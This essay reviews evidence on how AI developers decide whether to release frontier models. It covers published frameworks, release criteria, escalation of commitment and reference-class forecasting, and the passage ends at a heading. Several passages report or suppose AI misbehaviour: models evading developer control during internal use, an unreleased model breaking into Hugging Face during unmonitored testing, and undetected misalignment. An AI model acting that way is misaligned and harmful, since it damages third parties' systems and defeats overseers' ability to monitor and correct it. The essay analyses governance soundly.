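# Pre-mortems, red teams and structured debate in decisions to release AI models: the evidence

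## What a model release decision is and what would count as improving it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that is at or near the limit of what AI can do when its developer finishes training it. Before customers can use the model, someone must decide whether to release it, release it with limits (for example, only to vetted users), delay it, or cancel it. This is the release decision, or go/no-go decision.

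Several techniques from psychology, military planning and engineering may improve decisions about releasing AI models. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. A red team attacks the model or the reasoning behind the proposed decision. In a structured debate, two sides argue under fixed rules before a judge. All of these take staff time, and some delay products. Whether they are worth using depends on how companies make the decision now and what a better decision would be.

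### What the decision-makers have in front of them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under this policy, two documents contain most of the evidence for a release decision. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report, based mainly on automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability, such as troubleshooting the laboratory steps in making a biological weapon. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to elicit the ability. Reviewers who want more evidence can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, wet-lab studies or work by outside evaluators.

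If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report then sets out the routes by which severe harm could occur, the safeguard that covers each route, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follows the same order, with one assessment of the model before any mitigations are added and another of the residual risk afterwards.

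Neither company decides on test scores alone. OpenAI says the conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Pre-mortems and debates could matter here because people have to weigh the findings without a formula for combining them.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case must include the argument that leads from test results to that conclusion, not just the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases when they decide whether to develop or deploy a system.

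Companies have gone part of the way towards making safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star", and acknowledged how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models (models whose behaviour departs from what the developer intended) consists of eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, but says that two of them make such misalignment only "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger claim only if they are reasonably independent, so that a single hidden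 fault would not defeat several of them at once. More testing of the model may not settle whether they are, so someone has to attack the argument itself.

### Internal use comes first

A company's staff normally work with a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sandboxed (isolated) environments, internal deployment and external deployment. Meta distinguishes five kinds of deployment, ranging from internal use to trials with a small percentage of product users to open release. Open release means publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which a company cannot take back once they are published.

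The public release decision therefore comes late, and too late for some dangers. Outsiders cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, but a model could evade its developer's control inside the company, and Meta considers this risk about as probable in internal deployment as in any other kind. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The company had just had a security incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face, and it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. These were also go/no-go decisions, although they concerned training rather than release.

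Companies have begun to add formal checks at this earlier point. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber capability, and safeguards during development for any model in the most dangerous class. Anthropic describes a review process that precedes internal deployment. Early use also produces evidence for the later release decision. Meta commits to including risks observed in internal and trial deployments in the report that accompanies a release.

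### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI has the most explicit published division of roles. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the reports and makes a recommendation. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. These options do not include cancellation, and OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and only the board can overrule them.

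These roles may soon change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. The staffing beneath them is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains.

At Meta, research and product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more testing, requires more mitigations, or approves the model. In practice, the Chief AI Officer probably makes the decision, because the director works under that officer and Meta elsewhere requires the officer's approval for deployment. Meta's board has general oversight of product and regulatory compliance, but the framework's section on accountability does not give it an express power to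 reverse a launch like the one OpenAI's board has.

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule lists two Google DeepMind councils and one Google council as examples, but joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear who makes the final decision on a given model. Approving a plan for handling a dangerous capability is also narrower than approving a launch. Google DeepMind (2025) has since added explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable.

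Anthropic's arrangements have changed the most. The first version of its policy, in 2023, created a Responsible Scaling Officer and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate mitigations in time. Under version 2, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Risk Reports are central to the newer versions. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they appear every three to six months and cover threat models, evidence, mitigations and reviews of past decisions.

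The outside check at Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect members of the company's board. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has had to brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These arrangements allow for scrutiny but don't let the Trust stop a launch directly.

At OpenAI and Meta, the executive who decides whether to release a model also appoints or supervises the people who give the advice. A pre-mortem or red team inside the advisory process can change a release only by persuading that executive.

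Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determining whether a model meets them, and proceeding with development, sale or use only if it does. If the model fails, the developer has to hold it back, restrict it, withdraw it or add mitigations, and then assess it again.

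OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one company applies this. OpenAI treats a risk as systemic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the one in its Preparedness Framework. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the company does not deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the process for EU purposes. Under the Code, then, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and gives its reasons, but it is still judging its own model.

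### Two ways to be wrong

A company makes a false go when it releases a model it should have held back, and a false no-go when it holds back a model that was safe to release. A false go may result in deaths, thefts or a model nobody can recall. A false no-go costs the company revenue and deprives the public of any benefit the model would have brought to medicine, research or defence against hackers.

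A reviewer can cut either error to zero by accepting any amount of the other, so a technique that merely makes people more cautious has not improved anything yet. How much caution is right depends on the relative costs. Suppose *p* is the probability that a release would cause serious harm, *G* the cost of a false go and *N* the cost of a false no-go. Holding back makes sense when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which is the same as saying that *p* exceeds *N* / (*N* + *G*). If a false go is 19 times as costly as a false no-go, the break-even point is 5%. (Real decisions are less stark, because releasing with limits lowers both costs.)

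A false go (releasing a dangerous model) is also easier to detect than a false no-go (withholding a harmless one). A false go may lead to an incident, though a company can be lucky and avoid one. After a false no-go, the public never uses the model, so there is almost no evidence that it would have been harmless. Techniques that block launches will be overrated if evaluators count only incidents and underrated if they count only launch dates.

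### Overconfidence, groupthink and the Brier score

Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record justifies, as when someone is right 70% of the time about things they call 95% certain. Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972, happens when members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. The two reinforce each other, because a doubter who hears no objections stays quiet, and the person in charge takes the silence as evidence that they are right.

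Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose that for each of twenty launches, a safety team estimates a 10% chance of a serious jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards). If serious jailbreaks occur in two of the twenty, the team's estimates were well calibrated.

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Over many forecasts, forecasters can expect their best average score if they report the probabilities they believe. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 10% can expect to score 0.25, and one who says 30% can expect 0.21.

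The score also rewards forecasts that separate riskier launches from safer ones, which calibration does not measure. The team that said 10% for all twenty launches averages 0.09. A second team gives 50% to four launches and 0% to the other sixteen, and the two jailbreaks fall among the four. The second team is just as well calibrated, but it averages a better 0.05, and its forecasts show the decision-maker which launches to examine.

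The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of the worst outcomes. If no catastrophe follows, the scores of a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% differ by less than one ten-thousandth of a point, although the two forecasts could justify opposite decisions. Companies can usefully score themselves only on events that happen fairly often, such as jailbreaks, and must hope that skill at forecasting those carries over to catastrophes. Verbal forecasts such as "somewhat unlikely" can't be scored even for common events, because they don't give a numerical probability.

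### From a new concern to a better outcome

A technique is worth the effort only if four things happen in order. It must raise concerns that the decision-makers did not already have, the concerns must change their beliefs, the changed beliefs must change the decision, and the new decision must turn out better than the old one would have.

A pre-mortem or red team can fail to improve a release decision at any step. A pre-mortem may yield thirty ways for a launch to fail, all of them already in the Safeguards Report. A red team may find something new that the executives dismiss. Even a large change in belief may not affect the decision. With a break-even point of 5%, a decision-maker whose estimate of the risk rises from 8% to 30% would have held the model back anyway, while one whose estimate rises from 3% to 8% should now hold it back instead of releasing it. Changing the decision can also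 be a mistake, if the model was in fact safe.

Losses at each link compound. Suppose, using invented but not pessimistic figures, that a technique raises a new concern in 60% of reviews, half of those concerns shift beliefs, a fifth of those shifts alter the decision, and three-quarters of the altered decisions are improvements. Out of a hundred reviews, six decisions change, of which four or five get better and one or two get worse. The technique could still be well worth using if one of those changes averts a disaster. But a study that measured only new concerns would report 60%, far more than the share of decisions that improved.

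Most studies of these techniques measure only how many risks a group lists or how confident people are before and after an exercise, because researchers can collect both within an hour. Following a decision to its outcome takes months or years, and even then nobody can observe what the rejected option would have led to.

No one appears to have published a controlled study of real frontier release decisions, in which some launches got a pre-mortem or a debate and comparable launches did not. One reason is that such a study would need a very large sample. If one release in twenty led to serious harm and a technique cut that rate in half, a trial would need roughly 900 releases in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. The whole industry would take many years to release that many models, and the last models in the trial would have little in common with the first.

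## Fixing the release criteria before the results are in

Release criteria are conditions, written down in advance, that a model must meet before release. Nobody has run a trial on real releases, so the case for fixing the criteria early rests on experiments about hiring and commercial products, and on what AI companies have done with the criteria they published.

### Why late criteria favour the launch

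Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one reasonable safety test. A company that names its test beforehand will wrongly approve one dangerous model in five. If it waits for the results and could defend using any of five tests, then 67% of the time it can find at least one that the model passed, provided the tests err independently (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). Tests of the same model tend to err together, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 20%. This can happen without cheating, because all five tests are defensible and people who hope to launch will tend to find the one that the model passed more convincing.

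The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found that people adjusted their criteria in this way in the hiring experiments reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants rated education as more important to the job when the man had it than when the woman did, though they did not credit the man with better qualifications. When participants committed themselves to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

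That remedy worked because the participants did not yet know whom the criteria would favour. AI developers are rarely in that position. By the time a company sets criteria for a model, its staff have usually tested the predecessor and may have worked with early versions of the new model for weeks, so the criteria already reflect some of the results.

### Managers who keep a failing product

Escalation of commitment means persisting with a course of action after the evidence shows that stopping would be better. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played an executive who had to divide research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students whose division had done well, or who had inherited someone else's choice,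 gave it about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people spend more to prove they were right the first time. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways of reducing the effect. Setting a minimum target in advance helped, as did judging people on how they made the decision instead of on its outcome.

The closest analogue to a model release comes from marketing research. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to keep a new product that was failing after launch. Between 45% and 100% of them kept it, depending on the condition, according to Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*. Twenty academic experts saw the financial information, and all of them dropped the product. (The lower bound is uncertain, because the 2006 paper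 also gives a figure for the earlier control group that does not fit the range.)

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tested five decision aids. Giving managers better information helped little, as did asking them to write their own stopping rule at launch, which some then ignored. The aids that helped most were setting a rule for the managers in advance and bringing in a new decision-maker when it was time to choose. This is a problem for AI companies, which write their own rules and mostly leave the same executives to apply them.

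In the 2006 study, Biyalogorsky and colleagues looked for the cause by giving 142 MBA students and middle managers a case about a company deciding whether to spend $2.5 million on launching an improved truck valve. Some participants made the launch decision themselves and were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who decided. Two years later in the case, a production fault that nobody can correct has held down the valve's market share, and selling the equipment would bring in more than carrying on. Of the 130 participants who had backed the launch or probably would have, 68 (52%) carried on.

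Participants who had started out more optimistic read the same bad figures more favourably. They also changed their criteria. Before and after the bad news, each participant divided 100 points among market share, market growth and the competitor's response, according to how much each mattered to the product's success. The new information did not concern these weights, so they should not have changed. But participants gave a factor roughly two more points for every step their rating of it had risen, and gave fewer points to a factor whose rating had fallen. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants had done much the same with education and street experience.

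Biyalogorsky and colleagues also conclude that personal involvement in the launch did not drive the decision to carry on, because its effect lost statistical significance once they controlled for beliefs. Their figures support this less well than the finding about beliefs. The estimated effect hardly changed (the logistic regression coefficient fell from 0.85 to 0.80), and 0.80 still means that involvement more than doubled the odds of carrying on. The sample was too small to tell whether that was chance. A cautious company would assume that both causes matter, and look for a decision-maker who neither ordered the launch nor spent months hearing how good the product would be. Even that is only a partial remedy. In a study of commercial lending that the 2006 paper cites, changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not end it.

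Stopping rules can also backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave the valve case to 128 MBA students and told some of them that the product needed a market share of at least 25%. The product then fell just short, at 23.75%. A second experiment, with 129 students, used a minimum of 10% and a result of 9.5%. The table shows the share of students who kept the failing product.

| Who decides, and with what rule | Minimum 25%, result 23.75% | Minimum 10%, result 9.5% |
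|---|---|---|
| Launched the product, no stopping rule | 66.7% | 60% |
| Launched the product, stopping rule | 76.7% | 65% |
| New decision-maker, no stopping rule | 35.5% | 25% |
| New decision-maker, stopping rule | 68.8% | 56% |

New decision-makers without a rule did best in both experiments, and giving them a rule removed most of that advantage. Liang's explanation is that people are drawn to a goal that is almost within reach. Students with a rule thought the results less bad and the target more attainable. Part of their reasoning may have been sensible, since a stated minimum of 25% implies that 25% is good enough, and 23.75% is close to it. Students without a rule could compare the results only with the original, higher forecast. The experiments show that many people will overrule a limit after a narrow miss, even when they have no stake in the launch, so written criteria should specify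 what happens in that case. They do not show that stopping rules are harmful in general, because neither experiment included a group whose product missed the minimum by a wide margin.

All these studies gave individuals a written case about a decision made after launch. Evidence on decisions before launch comes from companies that develop products through gates, a series of reviews at which a project must earn its next round of funding. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources. At the early gates, the business case for a phone was too uncertain for anyone to refute. Later, better information was available, but managers were focused on finishing the project and were less inclined to update the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less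 likely. Data from a second company showed the same three patterns. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that attention saved the weak projects, but it covers funding decisions at real companies.

Frontier models follow a similar pattern. Early in training, evaluators can say little about what a model will be able to do. They know far more near release, but by then there is a launch date. The product's novelty probably makes it even harder to stop. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, suspected that managers would be more reluctant to give up innovative products than incremental ones, and the 2006 paper cites their results as support.

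A company's last mistake may also affect its next decision. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. Wrongly dropping a promising project made some managers, chiefly those who think in terms of gains, more likely to persist with the next failing one, while wrongly persisting with a project made others more willing to stop. By analogy, executives who held back a model and then watched a rival profit from a similar one may judge the next release poorly.

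### How firm the published criteria are

An AI company's threshold is a conditional stopping rule. If the model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. The rule restrains the company only if people can tell when the model has crossed the threshold and which safeguards would be enough.

Most published rules are too vague to fix release criteria in advance. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The thresholds often depend on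 words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and most companies use "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria come from a proposal modelled on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and its lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the evaluation. The scores are also based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Even so, a company that matched the best existing commitment among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

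A release criterion can include numbers and still depend on judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a fairly exact threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Deciding whether automation is such a cause requires judgment, as does deciding whether there is a "strong argument" that the risks are under control, which the policy requires once the threshold is crossed. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold or which mitigations will be enough.

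Anthropic's own experience supports this. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. When a model may or may not have crossed the threshold, reviewers are in much the same position as Liang's students with their 23.75%, except that the reviewers are also unsure of the number.

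### What the companies changed, and why

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after mitigations. OpenAI also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

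OpenAI said that before relaxing anything under this clause, it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, nevertheless called the update part of a race to the bottom. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. OpenAI also stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service.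 One outside researcher defended that change, arguing that persuasion is hard to measure before deployment.

OpenAI had different reasons for the rewrite it announced in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The warning signs about Astra also prompted the rewrite, as did an incident in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do and so had not been monitoring it. Along with the rewrite, the company made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

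Anthropic has moved furthest from its original commitments. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

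Some constraints remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its models add little to the total. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the Trust something close to a veto over the report, though not over a particular launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would presumably decide whether the case depends heavily enough on competitors to require that approval.

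A rival's release can be a good reason to decide differently. If people can already get the same help with a weapon from another company's model, holding back a second model prevents little misuse, so *p* in the break-even formula, the probability that this release causes serious harm, is lower. This argument does not apply to misalignment, because a competitor's launch does nothing to stop a company's own model from evading control. Several companies already measured risk against competitors in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could lower standards across the industry. Each company could truthfully say that it had added little risk, even as the total kept rising.

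### Telling learning from giving way

Companies should revise criteria that turn out to be wrong, so a revision is not in itself a bad sign. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. Publishing reasons helps, but a company can nearly always find a reason for a change. A more demanding test is whether the company would have made the same change, for the same reason, if the model awaiting release had easily met the old criterion. New evidence about a danger passes that test, as does the discovery that an evaluation measures the wrong thing, but the expense of complying does not.

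When a company loosens a release criterion, the old version should still govern any model already under evaluation, and the new one should apply from the next model. Stricter criteria can apply at once. Outsiders can check whether a company followed this rule, though they cannot observe what it would have done had the results been different. The rule removes the incentive to loosen a criterion just to launch the current model, and a company with a good reason for the change loses little by waiting for the next one. It will occasionally block a model that should have been released, because the old criterion really was faulty. The board could grant exceptions in writing.

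Anthropic's record contains cases on both sides. In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that rushed evaluators do a worse job of drawing out a model's abilities. That reason would hold whatever the results had been, though doubling the interval after a three-day overrun was generous. In May 2025 the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, but made it eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under that standard, so the timing fails the test whatever the merits of the change.

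OpenAI's clause about rivals is justified only for misuse that a rival's release has already made easy, not as an excuse for a model already under evaluation. The August 2026 rewrite is better justified. It responds to an actual break-out and an actual underestimate, and its monitoring rule is burdensome and stricter than what came before. But OpenAI began the rewrite when Astra was close to the most dangerous class, so it is worth checking whether the new text sets an easier standard for a model like Astra than the old one did.

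Anthropic's 2026 policy is the hardest to classify. The company changed its policy openly, explained why, and did so before the competitive situation it feared had come about, which counts against the suspicion that it was trying to rescue a particular launch. But it dropped the old thresholds two weeks after reporting that one of them had become hard to rule out. Its main stated reason is that it would lose its place at the frontier if it held back alone, not that it had found the models to be safer than it had thought. Anthropic does promise to try not to lower its goals merely because it cannot meet them, but this promise applies to the goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and not to its criteria for releasing a model.

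## Starting from base rates with reference-class forecasting

Release criteria set how much risk a company will accept, but someone still has to estimate the risk from a particular model. Reference-class forecasting starts with the record of similar past cases, then considers the model's test scores, safeguards and launch plan, which is where most people would begin.

### The inside view and the outside view

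Reference-class forecasting is based on a distinction the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew in 1979 between two ways of predicting an outcome. People who take the inside view think through the case at hand and the steps still to come, while those who take the outside view look at how similar cases turned out.

In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members, including a curriculum expert, estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the expert how long comparable teams had taken, which he knew but had not used in his estimate. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and he thought the present team was slightly below average.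 The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, gives a three-step procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past cases that is broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new case, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution. Forecasters who already have a best guess adjust it towards the class average and widen their range of plausible outcomes to match the class. The less accurate such guesses have been in the past, the further forecasters should adjust theirs.

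### Less optimism, same error

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for if everything went as badly as it could.

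In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish their assignments. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, and only 1% were about past problems. Most could remember missing an earlier prediction, but they attributed it to temporary circumstances.

Reminding people of their past experience was not enough to correct their optimism about when they would finish a task. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. One group first described how close to deadlines they usually finished, and still predicted a date that was a day too early. Another group also wrote a plausible story in which they finished this tutorial as late as they usually finished assignments. This nearly eliminated their average optimism, but some predictions were now too late instead of too early. Their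 predictions missed by 1.9 days on average, about the same as the 1.8 days for students who received no prompting.

A safety team that did the same with risk estimates might make them realistic on average without getting better at telling dangerous launches from safe ones. That would still help, since a team that always underestimates risk will release models it should have held back. But it may be hard to achieve. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) taught people to apply reference classes to personal projects, and their predictions became less optimistic in three of four studies.

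### Railways, roads and budgets

Most of the evidence from real decisions concerns construction costs. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct for this optimism. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate how large the correction should be.

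Their reference class for roads held 172 finished projects. Half had overrun by more than 15% and a fifth by more than 32%, so a local authority that wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 32% to its estimate. For rail, the class held 46 projects and the required addition was 57%. The promoter of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants who reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the 57% rail figure instead and arrived at £400 million.

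*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average overrun on large British projects fell from 38% before the new rules to 5% afterwards. Britain beat its target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell short by 17%. The British records from before the change no longer existed, so Park took the 38% from an earlier Treasury review. Part of the fall also comes from the larger budgets, since projects exceed their budgets less often when 32% or 57% is added to them. Larger budgets help a treasury predict its spending, but fewer overruns don't mean that officials have become better at picking out the bad projects.

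The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reaches a similar conclusion for rail, where cost estimates rose by an average of only 7% from stage to stage once the added sums and contingencies were included. But HS2, Britain's troubled high-speed railway, suggests that reference-class forecasting has limits. The department used it to set HS2's risk reserve before committing to build. In *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?*, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) argues that the problems were unclear goals, shifting priorities and too little development work before the commitment, rather than the mathematics.

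*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation runs a plan many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting predicted both cost and time best. But *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles on the method, reports that this test used data from a single construction project.

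Most of the other comparisons in their review also favour reference classes. An Icelandic study found no clear reason to adopt them, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. Research on Turkish building projects found that reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts early on, but simple regression and another statistical method did better once the design was finished. Something similar probably holds for AI models. Before anyone has tested a model, the record of its predecessors may be the best guide, but it should count for less as direct evidence accumulates.

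Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a dispute over why projects overrun. Some researchers blame complexity and plain error more than biased judgment, and object that reference-class forecasting corrects for past overruns without explaining them. A transport department can still use the method without knowing the causes, as long as they stay much the same from one railway to the next, but an AI company cannot assume they will stay the same from one generation of models to the next.

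### The Good Judgment Project

Construction budgets also differ greatly from yes-or-no questions about events. Evidence on such questions comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a university team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took under an hour and covered reference classes, averaging several estimates, and common biases.

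Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that trained forecasters were more accurate in each of the first two years. For example, in the middle weeks of a question, first-year volunteers who worked alone had an average Brier score of 0.36 with the training and 0.40 without it. (The tournament used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so scores for yes-or-no forecasts are twice what they would be on the scale used earlier.) Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years and found improvements of 6% to 12%, which few other methods of improving judgment have matched in a test this large.

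Reference classes can't explain all of the improvement from training. In the first year, some volunteers instead received scenario training, which taught them to imagine different futures and question their assumptions. Mellers and colleagues found this less effective than the training with reference classes. Chang and colleagues, who analysed a smaller group of active forecasters from the same year, found no difference, with improvements of 11% and 10%.

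In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes averaged a score of 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts with any box ticked (lower is better). This is the project's most direct evidence for the outside view, but it is only a correlation. Forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and may have done so when a good one was available. This kind of choice clearly affected the score for post-mortem analysis, which had the worst average of any principle (1.04), probably because people conduct post-mortems after forecasts that went wrong.

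The tournament did not test forecasts of rare disasters. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.5, and untrained forecasters did only a little better, at about 0.4, so most of the questions must have been quite uncertain. If the events had happened only 2% of the time, anyone could have scored about 0.04 by always answering 2%.

### Forty releases without a severe incident

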